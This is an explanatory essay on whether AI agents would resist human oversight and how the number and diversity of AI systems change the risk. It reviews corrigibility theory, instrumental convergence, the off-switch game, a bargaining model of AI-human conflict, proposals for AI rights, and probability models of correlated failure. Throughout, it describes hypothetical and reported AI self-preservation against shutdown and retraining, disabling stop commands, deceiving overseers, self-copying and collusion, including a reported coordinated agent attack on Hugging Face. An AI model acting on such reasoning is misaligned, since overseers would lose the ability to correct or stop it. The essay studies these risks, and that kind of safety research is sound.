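# Whether AI systems would resist human control, and how their number and diversity affect the risk

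## The two questions and the terms they need

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Companies now give agents whole pieces of work and some freedom in how to do them. This raises the first question, which is whether an agent with enough freedom would come to resist the people in charge of it. Many developers build agents, and one developer can run thousands at a time, so the second question is whether a larger and more varied population of AI systems makes serious harm to people more or less likely.

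An answer to the first question does not settle the second. Suppose every agent had some small tendency to resist. A world with many agents might still be fairly safe if the others reported or blocked the one that acted on the tendency, but it might be worse than a world with a single agent if the others joined in. Now suppose agents almost never resist. A large population would still give the rare exception many chances to appear, and the damage would depend on how the surrounding systems responded. Neither question is hypothetical any longer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

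### Agents, oversight and resistance

*The AI Agent Index* (2025) points out that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition, and recent attempts to define it mostly treat agency as a matter of degree. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Chan and colleagues look for four characteristics: the system can reach a goal without being told how, it affects the world with no person in between, it behaves as if it had a particular objective, and it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. A chatbot that answers a tax question shows little of any of these. The same model shows a fair amount of all four when it has access to a company's accounts and instructions to prepare its tax return, so whether a system is an agent depends on its tools and task as well as the model.

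Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades autonomy in levels, from a system that can do a single automated task to a fully autonomous one, which by their definition is no longer under the control of the person it works for. The top level therefore can't help answer whether agents would resist control. That question matters at lower levels, where people can still intervene but the agent has enough autonomy to make intervention difficult.

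Human oversight is people's ability to watch, correct, restrict, retrain or shut down an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides it into monitoring, in which people follow what the system does, and intervention, in which they act when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets this to mean that the overseer must be prepared and able to intervene, but need not take part in every decision. An engineer who can stop a system but doesn't know when to do so would not meet this standard. Oversight can therefore fail because nobody competent was watching, even if the AI system did nothing to undermine it.

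Resistance is action by an AI system that prevents or weakens oversight, whatever the motive. Disabling a monitor is resistance, and so is lying to the people who check the work, or copying the system to a computer they cannot reach. The technical literature has a word for the opposite disposition. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists correction from outside, and they set four requirements:

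- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds further systems.

Corrigibility requires more than not resisting. An agent that notices its shutdown button is broken and keeps working without telling anyone is not corrigible, even though it hasn't resisted.

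Open disagreement does not count as resistance either. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, allows Claude to object strongly to a correction and to decline to take part in morally abhorrent projects, as a conscientious objector might. It forbids lying, sabotage and attempts to escape. The document also ties oversight to legitimate authority, so Claude owes no cooperation to someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves).

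Policy writing more often uses the phrase "loss of control", which refers to an outcome, whereas resistance is something an agent does. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared definitions of the phrase and found that they disagree even on whether people could regain control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies it to any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The report says this would require the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the opportunity. Whether agents would resist is mostly a question about propensity. A very skilled agent might never try to resist, and one with the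 propensity might fail for lack of skill.

### Mistakes, unfinished tasks and objections

Someone who reports that an AI agent "would not stop" may mean any of three things. Suppose an administrator orders an agent to halt while it is moving a hospital's appointment records to a new database. The agent may carry on because it misread the order or mistook it for part of the data. It may read the order correctly but disable the stop command because training rewarded finished work and a half-moved database counts as failure. Or it may disable the command because its goals include freedom from that kind of control, in which case it would do so even if it had no task to finish.

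The misreading differs from the other two cases in what the system knows. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, written at Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use "mistake" for harm that the system did not know its outputs would cause. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line, unaware that the line needed maintenance. They use "misalignment" for harm that the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. They acknowledge that they define knowing very broadly. Their definition covers a learned "instinctive" bias, and even the case of a model that training has led to believe that some harmful action is good and the developer is wrong. This suits engineers who want to group problems by remedy, but the boundary is vague enough that two honest investigators could classify the same incident differently.

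A hostile system is one that knowingly acts against the people it should answer to, whether or not it hates them. A system that acts against them by mistake is not hostile. The agent that disables the stop command to get the records moved is hostile in this sense, because it knowingly takes away the hospital's ability to stop it, though some readers will find the word too strong for that case. A system can also be hostile without resisting control. For example, it could knowingly damage its owner's business and leave every monitor running.

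The right response depends on the agent's motive. If the agent misread an order, a clearer one would fix the problem. If it resists in order to finish its task, training it to treat stopping on request as part of doing the job well might change its behavior. Neither remedy would work on an agent that objects to oversight itself, and such an agent might comply for a while and wait for a better moment to resist. Because motives can differ in this way, an experiment in which an agent protects its task is weak evidence that agents object to being overseen.

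Most of the theory concerns agents that resist control as a means to some other goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will share intermediate aims, such as staying in operation. Soares and colleagues derive the incentive to resist from the goal alone, because an agent that wants some result will usually get more of it by continuing to run with that goal intact. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that an AI system might instead value power for its own sake, but he considers such scenarios much less central.

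### Few constraints, and what "dissatisfied" can mean

An agent with few constraints has broad permissions, runs unattended for a long time, and has been trained to refuse few requests. Stix and colleagues distinguish permissions from affordances, which are the resources and opportunities an agent has for affecting the world. For example, an agent may run on a computer connected to a payment system, which is an affordance, but lack permission to pay anyone. They recommend limiting both to what the task needs. The setting also affects the risk. In their example, a military system that transliterates archival documents poses a different risk from one in active use for targeting.

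Long unattended runs by AI agents are already common in software work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, on most subscription plans, the company's coding agent would by default no longer ask the user to approve each action. Instead, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent looks for another route when it is blocked. Anthropic said the change lets the agent work longer on its own and that, in its tests, the check detected dangerous commands better than manual review did. Fewer human approvals therefore need not mean weaker safeguards, but people see less of what the agent is doing while it works.

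Shah and colleagues describe how developers, after a model's main training, teach it to refuse harmful requests. A model that rarely refuses is more obedient to its users, including any who may ask for help in getting round the developer's controls. Bengio and colleagues take seriously the possibility that someone will design or instruct an AI system to undermine control, whether from malice or from a belief that people should have less control over AI. An agent that refuses nothing could therefore resist its developer without having any goal of its own to do so.

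Nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything, and Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain", but we can define what it would mean for such an agent to be dissatisfied with its position without referring to feelings. In an essay on the conditions under which an AI system would "go rogue", by which he means seek power in problematic and unintended ways, Carlsmith compares the best rogue option open to the system with the best permitted one. He uses "non-rogue satisfaction" to mean how good the permitted option is by the standard of the system's own motivations. On this usage, a system is dissatisfied if everything it is allowed to do scores low by its own goals. This describes only how the system ranks its options, so the term could apply even to a chess program.

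An AI system's level of satisfaction is only one factor in whether it goes rogue. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who considers stealing from her company by hacking its payment system. Her decision depends on her salary, but also on how much she could steal, her chance of success, the consequences of getting caught and her scruples about theft. Likewise, a dissatisfied AI system could be harmless because rogue behaviour had no prospect of working, and a reasonably satisfied one could still be dangerous because a large gain was easy to get.

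### Number is not diversity

Five models from five developers may be more varied than a thousand copies of one model. Copies are running instances of the same trained model. They can act differently because each has its own instructions and circumstances, but they all share any flaw that training put into the model. Independently built systems have developers, data and training that differ enough that a flaw in one need not appear in another.

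AI systems from five different companies may still share the same flaw if the developers trained them on largely the same data or borrowed one another's methods. Correlated failure means that several systems go wrong together because of a shared cause. That cause can also lie outside the models, for instance in a tool that all five use.

The number of AI systems does not show how power is distributed. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future "unipolar" if a single superintelligent AI shapes it and "multipolar" if several do. More loosely, a world is unipolar if one AI system or its owner is dominant, and multipolar if several hold comparable power. A million copies directed by one company could make a world unipolar, while two evenly matched rivals are enough to make it multipolar.

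AI systems may also collude, which means cooperating against the interests of the people in charge of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025), which announces a report on multi-agent risks, lists collusion alongside miscoordination, where systems fail to cooperate despite shared goals, and conflict, where they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. Miscoordination and conflict can hurt people even when every system is doing what its owner wants. A hostile outcome is narrower. It is serious harm to people that one or more hostile systems succeed in causing.

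### Three readings of "overall risk"

Whether a larger and more varied population of AI systems raises the overall risk depends on what "risk" means. It could mean the chance that at least one system turns hostile, the chance that most do, or the chance that a hostile system succeeds in doing serious harm.

Adding more AI systems can hardly reduce the chance that at least one resists human control. Each new system is another opportunity for something to go wrong, unless its presence changes how the others behave. Diversity tends to raise the chance further, because a new design brings new possible flaws, while another copy mostly repeats a design already in use, though in new situations. Even a minor incident would count. In a population of millions, one agent that knowingly lies to its user about a test result is enough, though hardly anyone would notice.

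Diversity usually lowers the chance that most systems turn hostile. A single flaw can turn every copy of a system hostile at once, whereas many separate flaws would have to occur together to turn most independently built systems hostile. Probability models can quantify this effect, but the reasoning holds only if a typical system is more likely to stay loyal than not. If training normally produced hostile systems, diversity would supply a few loyal exceptions and leave the majority hostile.

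Whether a hostile AI system succeeds depends on what other AI systems and people do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. They compare a world with one superintelligence, which has a 90% chance of being misaligned, to a world with many, about a tenth of them aligned. Most of the systems in the second world would almost certainly be misaligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still tentatively consider it safer, because the aligned systems would advocate for humanity and people could keep some influence as members of a coalition. They acknowledge that people might instead become casualties of a long war between AI systems.

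Carlsmith is warier of relying on AI systems to check one another. The arrangement fails if they collude against people, or if each separately stops working for the humans who are supposed to direct it.

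## Theoretical arguments that an AI agent would or would not resist oversight

The best-known argument that AI agents would resist oversight concerns a robot built only to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro warned that unless its builders designed it very carefully, such a robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It would do so even if nobody had programmed it to and it had no fear of death.

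A robot has the goal of playing good chess, next week as well as today. It chooses between plans by predicting how much good chess each would lead to. In some of those predictions, a person turns it off tonight and it plays no more chess. A plan that includes disabling the off switch avoids this outcome, so it scores higher than the same plan without that step, and the robot disables the switch. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) remarked that his nine-year-old nephew easily explained this to friends.

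In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) extended the argument from chess to a wide range of final goals, and called this the instrumental convergence thesis. The intermediate aims he listed include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, we can't count on an agent to abandon a pointless or harmful goal as it becomes more intelligent.

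Bostrom considers keeping its goals an even more basic motive for a software agent than survival. The agent can copy itself, so losing one copy matters little if the others keep pursuing the same goal. Retraining is a bigger threat because it changes the goal. An agent that aims to make paperclips would predict fewer paperclips if engineers gave it a different aim. By this reasoning, people should meet less resistance when they stop a single running instance than when they try to retrain the model.

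### What the argument assumes

Bostrom quotes Omohundro's description of these drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so neither of them thinks that every possible agent would resist. The argument applies to an agent that meets five conditions:

- It consistently chooses whatever it expects to serve its goal best.
- Its goal depends on what happens after people might intervene.
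- It knows that they might intervene, and it has some way to prevent them.
- The gain from resisting outweighs the risk of failure and anything else the agent values.
- It treats its goal as settled, so an order to stop gives it no reason to doubt that it is doing the right thing.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects to Omohundro's example of a chess robot that resists being turned off, on the grounds that an ordinary chess program has no way to prevent intervention. It searches through chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search, so more computing power would never lead it to consider the power cable. This is a good objection to the example as Omohundro told it, but it does not apply to an agent that can run commands on a computer, because those commands may be able to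 change the process that monitors the agent.

### How goal-directed agents would be

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) disputes the assumption that AI agents would pursue their goals as consistently as a "utility maximiser", a system that always does what it expects to produce the best outcome on some fixed scale. She agrees that a utility maximiser would have reason to control nearly everything, but argues that a system can tend to bring about some result without taking every opportunity to do so. She describes a range that starts with a thermostat and, much further along, includes a system that would keep a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire.

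Grace thinks many useful AI systems could be what she calls weak pseudo-agents. One might tidy a house by following a huge number of rules of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It would not look for strange new ways to make the house tidier, and it would not try to stop its owner from switching it off unless one of the rules happened to cover the switch. She also doubts that the market would reward extreme goal-directedness, because employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who advances the company's success in unforeseen ways.

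One reply is that people will build goal-directed systems on purpose. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that agents built on language models can replace human labour, which makes them very profitable. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, also argues that people will build such systems, quoting the aim in OpenAI's charter of building "highly autonomous systems". Grace had described a world in which her objection held, where demand was mostly for systems that transform an input in a known way, as an image generator does. The market has instead developed as Tarsney and Goldstein argued, and companies now sell agents that work for hours on their own. Still, an agent can finish a long programming job without being anything like a utility maximiser, so the commercial success of agents answers only part of her objection.

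Omohundro expects agents to become more consistent in their preferences over time. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles for ever, spending money and fuel without improving its position by its own standards. Other agents could also exploit the inconsistency by offering it a series of trades that it would accept one by one but that together left it poorer. Omohundro expects competition to remove such weaknesses, and self-modifying systems to look for them before anyone exploits them.

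Grace accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it reliably makes an agent consistent. Her example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it has been inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Bostrom concedes that an agent has little to gain from removing its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit them. Neither side has answered the empirical questions of how fast a real system would become more consistent and how consistent it would have to be before it was dangerous.

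Grace also argues that only long-term goals give an agent a reason to take over the world. For example, someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time getting rich. This argument is persuasive about world domination but less reassuring about oversight, because an agent with an hour-long task still has a reason to avoid being stopped during that hour. Short-term goals should therefore make resistance smaller and briefer, but they don't remove the motive for it.

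Another of her objections is that an AI system's values need not match ours exactly. People's values differ too, and nobody thinks every such difference is a catastrophe. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that having values close to ours may not be enough to protect oversight. An agent that cared about human welfare would have no reason to wipe people out, but it might still want to reduce the chance that they would override it. It could do so without hurting anyone, for example by making itself so indispensable that people never used their formal authority over it. Clark's argument applies only to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no value in having people correct their mistakes.

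### Why an incentive may not lead to action

Philosophers have also questioned whether an agent will pursue power just because power would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI agent might likewise have other goals that would stop it from seizing power. Thorstad adds that arguments for catastrophe need the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

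Resisting oversight requires far less than causing a catastrophe. Disabling a monitor to finish a task is closer to padding an expense claim than to robbing a bank, and many people with decent values pad their expenses. Thorstad's distinction is therefore a stronger objection to predictions of catastrophe than to predictions of resistance.

He also doubts that training would give advanced systems drastically bad goals. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise an absurd reading of its instructions, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would act, since an agent might describe the right action in conversation and do something else during a task. Experiments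 in which models face shutdown test this more directly.

Formal work has narrowed the disagreement somewhat. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions (rules that score what an agent does) make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments where someone can shut the agent down have those symmetries. But "most" here means most of all possible reward functions, and training doesn't pick one at random. Tarsney adds that such theorems rest on fairly specific assumptions about goals and environments.

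In his own version, he asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its final goals except that it pursued them rationally. He concludes that power is a convergent goal, but that we can often predict little from this. If one option brings money and another brings information, we may be unable to say which gives the agent more power until we know what it wants. The prediction is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

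Clark quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who is more sceptical that an agent would try to survive. Gallow concludes that, if an agent's desires are randomly selected, "we should not give better than even odds" to its making choices that promote its own survival. Clark replies that we don't need to consider random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. Clark concedes that this incentive to avoid shutdown doesn't tell us what the agent will do.

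### The off-switch game

An agent that treated its goal as open to correction would have a reason to accept oversight. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure whether an action it is considering would be good or bad for them. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

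Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Suppose also that the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
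| Defer to a person who errs at rate *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6 − 10*e* |

Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 4 more than acting, because the person blocks the bad action and so avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 10. This advantage shrinks as the person's error rate rises. At an error rate of 0.2, deferring is worth 4 and acting is worth 2. At 0.4 the two are equal, and above 0.4 the robot estimates that it would serve the person better by ignoring them.

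The threshold of 0.4 equals the probability that the action is bad. With these symmetrical payoffs, a robot that thinks the action is probably good should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, it would defer only to someone who was wrong less than 1% of the time.

A robot that is certain of what the person wants has nothing to gain from deferring. If it is sure the action is worth +10, acting yields 10 and deferring yields 10(1 − *e*), which is lower unless the person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, deferring is optimal for such a robot only if the person is perfectly rational. A confident robot would bypass people for the same reason whether or not it was right about what they want.

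Sometimes ignoring a person is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident agent could wrongly ignore competent adults too. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a version in which the robot learns about the person's preferences from what they communicate. If the person is fallible, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not always enough to prevent this, as the table shows for error rates above 0.4.

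Developers can't simply make agents as uncertain as possible, because an agent that had no idea what its user wanted would keep asking for approval and get little done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows more steeply when the agent has more actions to choose from. They also note that their model treats the person's decision as the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. With other sources, a robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

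The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a person who wants to delete some files knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, while the AI assistant knows only which system the deletion code was written for. If the assistant always waits for permission, the pair's expected payoff is at most 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older type of code without asking and waits only when the code is of the newer type. Running the older code on the wrong system does little harm, but running the newer code on the wrong system could crash the computer. The best policy therefore sometimes has the assistant act without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant wants what the person wants. Garber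 and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information led the assistant to defer less.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead specifies a small set of utilities that guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of the off-switch game. The guarantee holds for an agent that has those utilities. Goldstein stresses that developers don't give present-day AI systems goals directly, and that the systems acquire them through training. So the off-switch results show that a capable agent could have good reason to accept oversight, but they don't show that current training methods produce such agents.

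### Oversight as a bargain

The robot in the off-switch game has the same goals as the person. Goldstein instead considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He applies the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why most conflicts end without violence. Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would usually prefer some way of dividing it to a war.

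Suppose an AI and people could fight over a prize worth 100, which might consist of computing power, money and freedom to act. The AI would have a 0.3 chance of winning everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The AI therefore expects 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from a fight, and people expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60. Both sides should prefer a deal that gives the AI between 20 and 40 and leaves people the rest. In Goldstein's own illustration, war destroys a fifth of the prize instead, which moves the range to between 24 and 44.

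By this reasoning, an AI system is dissatisfied if its share under oversight is below what it would expect from fighting, which here is 20. This is more exact than defining dissatisfaction as a low score by the system's own goals. A system with a share of 25 might like more but has no reason to fight for it. The threshold depends on the system's power. With only a 0.05 chance of winning, the system would expect −5 from fighting, so it would do better to accept a share of nothing. A more capable successor given the same share might fight.

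Dissatisfaction need not lead to conflict. If the AI's share is 10, people could raise it to 30, and both sides would be better off than if they fought. Goldstein worries that the two sides might fail to reach such a deal or be unable to rely on it.

People and the AI could fail to reach a bargain because they disagree about who would win. Suppose people still put the AI's chance of winning at 0.3, but the AI puts it at 0.6. The AI now expects 50 from fighting and people expect 60, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. Since each side loses 10 by fighting, a bargain is impossible if the AI's estimate of its own chances is more than 0.2 above people's estimate.

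Goldstein thinks people and AI systems are especially likely to disagree about who would win a conflict between them. Multiple-choice test scores are a poor guide to the outcome, and there are no earlier wars between them to learn from. People who assume that AI systems will always be docile may think they can't lose. Each side could also gain by bluffing. The danger comes when each side is more optimistic about its own chances than the other side is. Uncertainty alone wouldn't cause a war, since both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds.

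Even if people and an AI agree on the odds of winning a war, a deal may fail because the AI is becoming more powerful. Suppose there is a prize of 100 this year and another next year, whoever wins a war this year takes both, and each side loses 10 by fighting. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will be 0.9 next year. If people fight now, they expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If they keep the peace, they get at most 100 this year, even if the AI offers them everything. They get at most 20 next year, because the AI will then expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from fighting. Their total is at most 120, so they would do better to attack now.

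The AI could promise to take only 60 next year. People would then get 140 in total, and the AI's 60 would be more than the 50 it expects from fighting now. Both would prefer this to war, but next year the AI would have no reason to keep its promise. The AI might also strike first if it foresaw an attack. A smaller change in power would be less dangerous. If the AI's chance rose only to 0.7, people could get up to 140 without any promise, and peace would still be possible. This is why Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in capability and about AI systems that improve themselves.

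Bostrom suggests that an agent could make its promises binding by adopting a final goal of keeping them and letting others verify that goal. But people would need to be able to read an AI system's goals reliably, and Goldstein counts our inability to do this among the causes of conflict.

Oversight is especially hard to bargain over because it affects the balance of power. An AI system that accepts an off switch loses power it could use in later bargaining, and so do people who give up the switch. Goldstein sees the same problem in a right for AI systems to improve themselves, since even a limited right would shift some power to them.

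### Giving AI systems rights

Goldstein proposes giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with people, an idea he and Peter Salib develop in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). He also suggests political rights, including citizenship in existing states. He proposes these rights to make people safer, so his case for them doesn't depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

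In the bargaining model, rights could raise an AI system's share under oversight from, say, 10 to 25, which is more than it would expect from fighting. Rights could also allow trade, which would give both sides more to lose from a war. If each side lost 20 instead of 10 in a war, the AI would expect only 10 from fighting and people would expect 50, so both would prefer any deal that gave the AI between 10 and 50 to war. Because that range is wider, such a deal could exist even if the two sides disagreed more about who would win.

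The proposal is only useful for systems with fairly stable goals of their own. If Grace is right that many agents will be weakly goal-directed, those agents won't have the dissatisfaction that rights are meant to relieve. Grace also doubts that AI systems would quickly gain power, partly because they may lack wages and legal rights, with the proceeds of their work going to their owners. Property rights would remove that obstacle. An AI system could spend its earnings on computing power, and a deal meant to keep the peace would then shift power towards the AI.

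An AI system would also need a larger share to keep the peace as its power grew. A system with a 0.3 chance of winning would accept a share of 25, but at 0.6 it would expect 50 from fighting. Goldstein separately proposes limits on the growth of AI capabilities, and rights look much less secure without them. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates only because it benefits could turn against people as soon as it expected to do better without them. Goldstein accepts that his model doesn't cover AI systems vastly stronger than humanity. He compares that case to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses so little by fighting that it has no reason to bargain.

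## Probability models of how number and diversity change the risk

Theory does not settle how likely any one agent is to turn against the people in charge of it, so models of a population of agents assume a probability. Suppose there are 11 AI systems, each with a 5% chance of being hostile. The 5% is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure.

### Eleven systems

Suppose each of 11 AI systems has a 5% chance of being hostile, and the systems are independent, so learning that one is hostile doesn't change the probability that any other is. The chance that none is hostile is 0.95¹¹, or about 57%, so the chance that at least one is hostile is about 43%. In general, for *n* independent systems that are each hostile with probability *p*, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 101 systems at the same 5%, it is over 99%.

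A hostile majority requires at least six of the 11 systems. There are 462 ways to choose six, and for each choice the probability that only those six are hostile is 0.05⁶ × 0.95⁵. Adding the much smaller chances of seven or more gives a total of about 6 in a million.

Suppose the systems share some of their training data. Half the time, a single shared cause determines whether all 11 are hostile, with probability 5%, or all sound. The other half of the time they are independent, as before. Any one system still has a 5% chance of being hostile. The chance of at least one hostile system falls to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 43%, or about 24%. The chance of a hostile majority rises to about 2.5%, which is more than 4,000 times what it was. The last column of the table shows the case in which the shared cause always determines the outcome.

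| Hostile systems among 11 | All independent | Shared cause decides half the time | Shared cause always decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 43% | 24% | 5% |
| At least 2 | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| At least 3 | 1.5% | 3.3% | 5% |
| At least 6 (a majority) | 0.0006% | 2.5% | 5% |

The average number of hostile systems is 0.55 in every column. A shared cause changes only whether they appear singly or all at once. With these numbers, diversity raises the risk if one or two hostile systems are enough to do serious harm, and lowers it if it takes three or more. The top row is therefore the relevant one for the risk from a single agent with access to a dangerous laboratory, and the bottom row for the risk of AI systems overpowering everyone else.

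Adding more systems doesn't remove the risk from a shared cause. With 101 systems instead of 11, the chance that independent flaws produce a hostile majority becomes negligible, but the total risk stays at 2.5% because the shared cause is just as likely. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a similar result for fleets of agents built on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses). They measure risk by the average loss in the worst cases, and show that the shared model sets a floor under this loss however large the fleet grows. Making the agents more varied can stop a fault from spreading between them, but the floor falls only if developers prevent the fault or end the dependence on a common model. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative parameters in their examples, so they show that the floor exists but don't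 estimate how high it is.

All this assumes that a typical system is sound. If each system instead has a 60% chance of being hostile, 11 independent systems have a hostile majority about 75% of the time. That falls to 68% if a shared cause decides half the time, and to 60% if it always does. At least one hostile system is almost certain if the systems are independent, but the chance is 80% if a shared cause decides half the time and 60% if it always does. Diversity therefore raises both risks in this case. Adding independent systems makes a hostile majority even more likely, with a chance of about 98% for 101 systems. The same arithmetic underlies Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a larger jury of independent voters is more reliable if each voter is usually right and less reliable if each is usually wrong.

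Even then, diversity makes it less likely that every system is hostile, though this helps only if the loyal systems can counter the others. If each system has a 60% chance of being hostile, all 11 are hostile only 0.4% of the time when they are independent, but 60% of the time when a shared cause always decides whether they are hostile. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine superintelligences that each have a 90% chance of being misaligned. At least one of 11 such systems would be aligned 69% of the time if they were independent.

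### One destroyer in a large population

The top row of the table matters most when the population is very large and one bad actor is enough. Forethought, a research organisation, models this case in *The value of moral diversity*. Its model covers all powerholders, meaning whoever shapes the future after AI has greatly advanced, and assumes that any two of them differ about as much as two randomly chosen living people. It does not estimate how AI systems behave.

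Some small fraction of powerholders are "destroyers", who would destroy a great deal of value if they could. A destroyer might set off a physical process that destroys the universe, or threaten to do so to extort concessions. Forethought puts the fraction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely, but calls this a wild guess.

If we knew that the rate was exactly 1 in a million, the risk would climb steeply around one population size. A hundred thousand powerholders would include a destroyer about 10% of the time, and ten million almost always would. Uncertainty about the rate spreads the climb out. Averaging the chance of at least one destroyer over Forethought's range gives these figures:

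| Powerholders | Chance of at least one destroyer |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 31% |
| 1 million | 56% |
| 10 million | 80% |
| 100 million | 98% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders, except the last, adds a little under 25 percentage points to the estimated risk. This is what Forethought means when it estimates that the risk grows logarithmically up to about 100 million powerholders. Adding 10,000 powerholders to a population of 10,000 therefore raises the estimated risk far more than adding 10,000 to a population of a million.

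A larger population is also more likely to include the rare people who would do unusual good. When Forethought includes them, adding powerholders helps up to about 10,000 and does harm after that. Forethought gives the destroyer model less weight than its other models because it doubts that one actor could do so much damage alone. Other powerholders would probably foresee the danger and could, for example, demand binding commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system.

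To apply this to AI systems, one would have to replace the guess about people with a guess about machines and decide what counts as a separate draw. A million copies of one model are closer to one draw than to a million, at least for flaws that come from training.

### Whether the others could stop a hostile system

A count of hostile systems does not measure whether they succeed. An undated blog post, *“Redundant” AI alignment*, models a world in which people have largely solved alignment but want a safeguard. They run many superhuman AI systems, each looking after different people, and hope that if one gets out of control, the others will shut it down.

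Each system in the model has a capability, drawn at random and independently of the others, and some probability of trying to escape control. A system that tries to escape succeeds if its capability exceeds what the others can use against it. The blogger calls a successful escape a catastrophe. Most of the model consists of different assumptions about how much capability the others can use.

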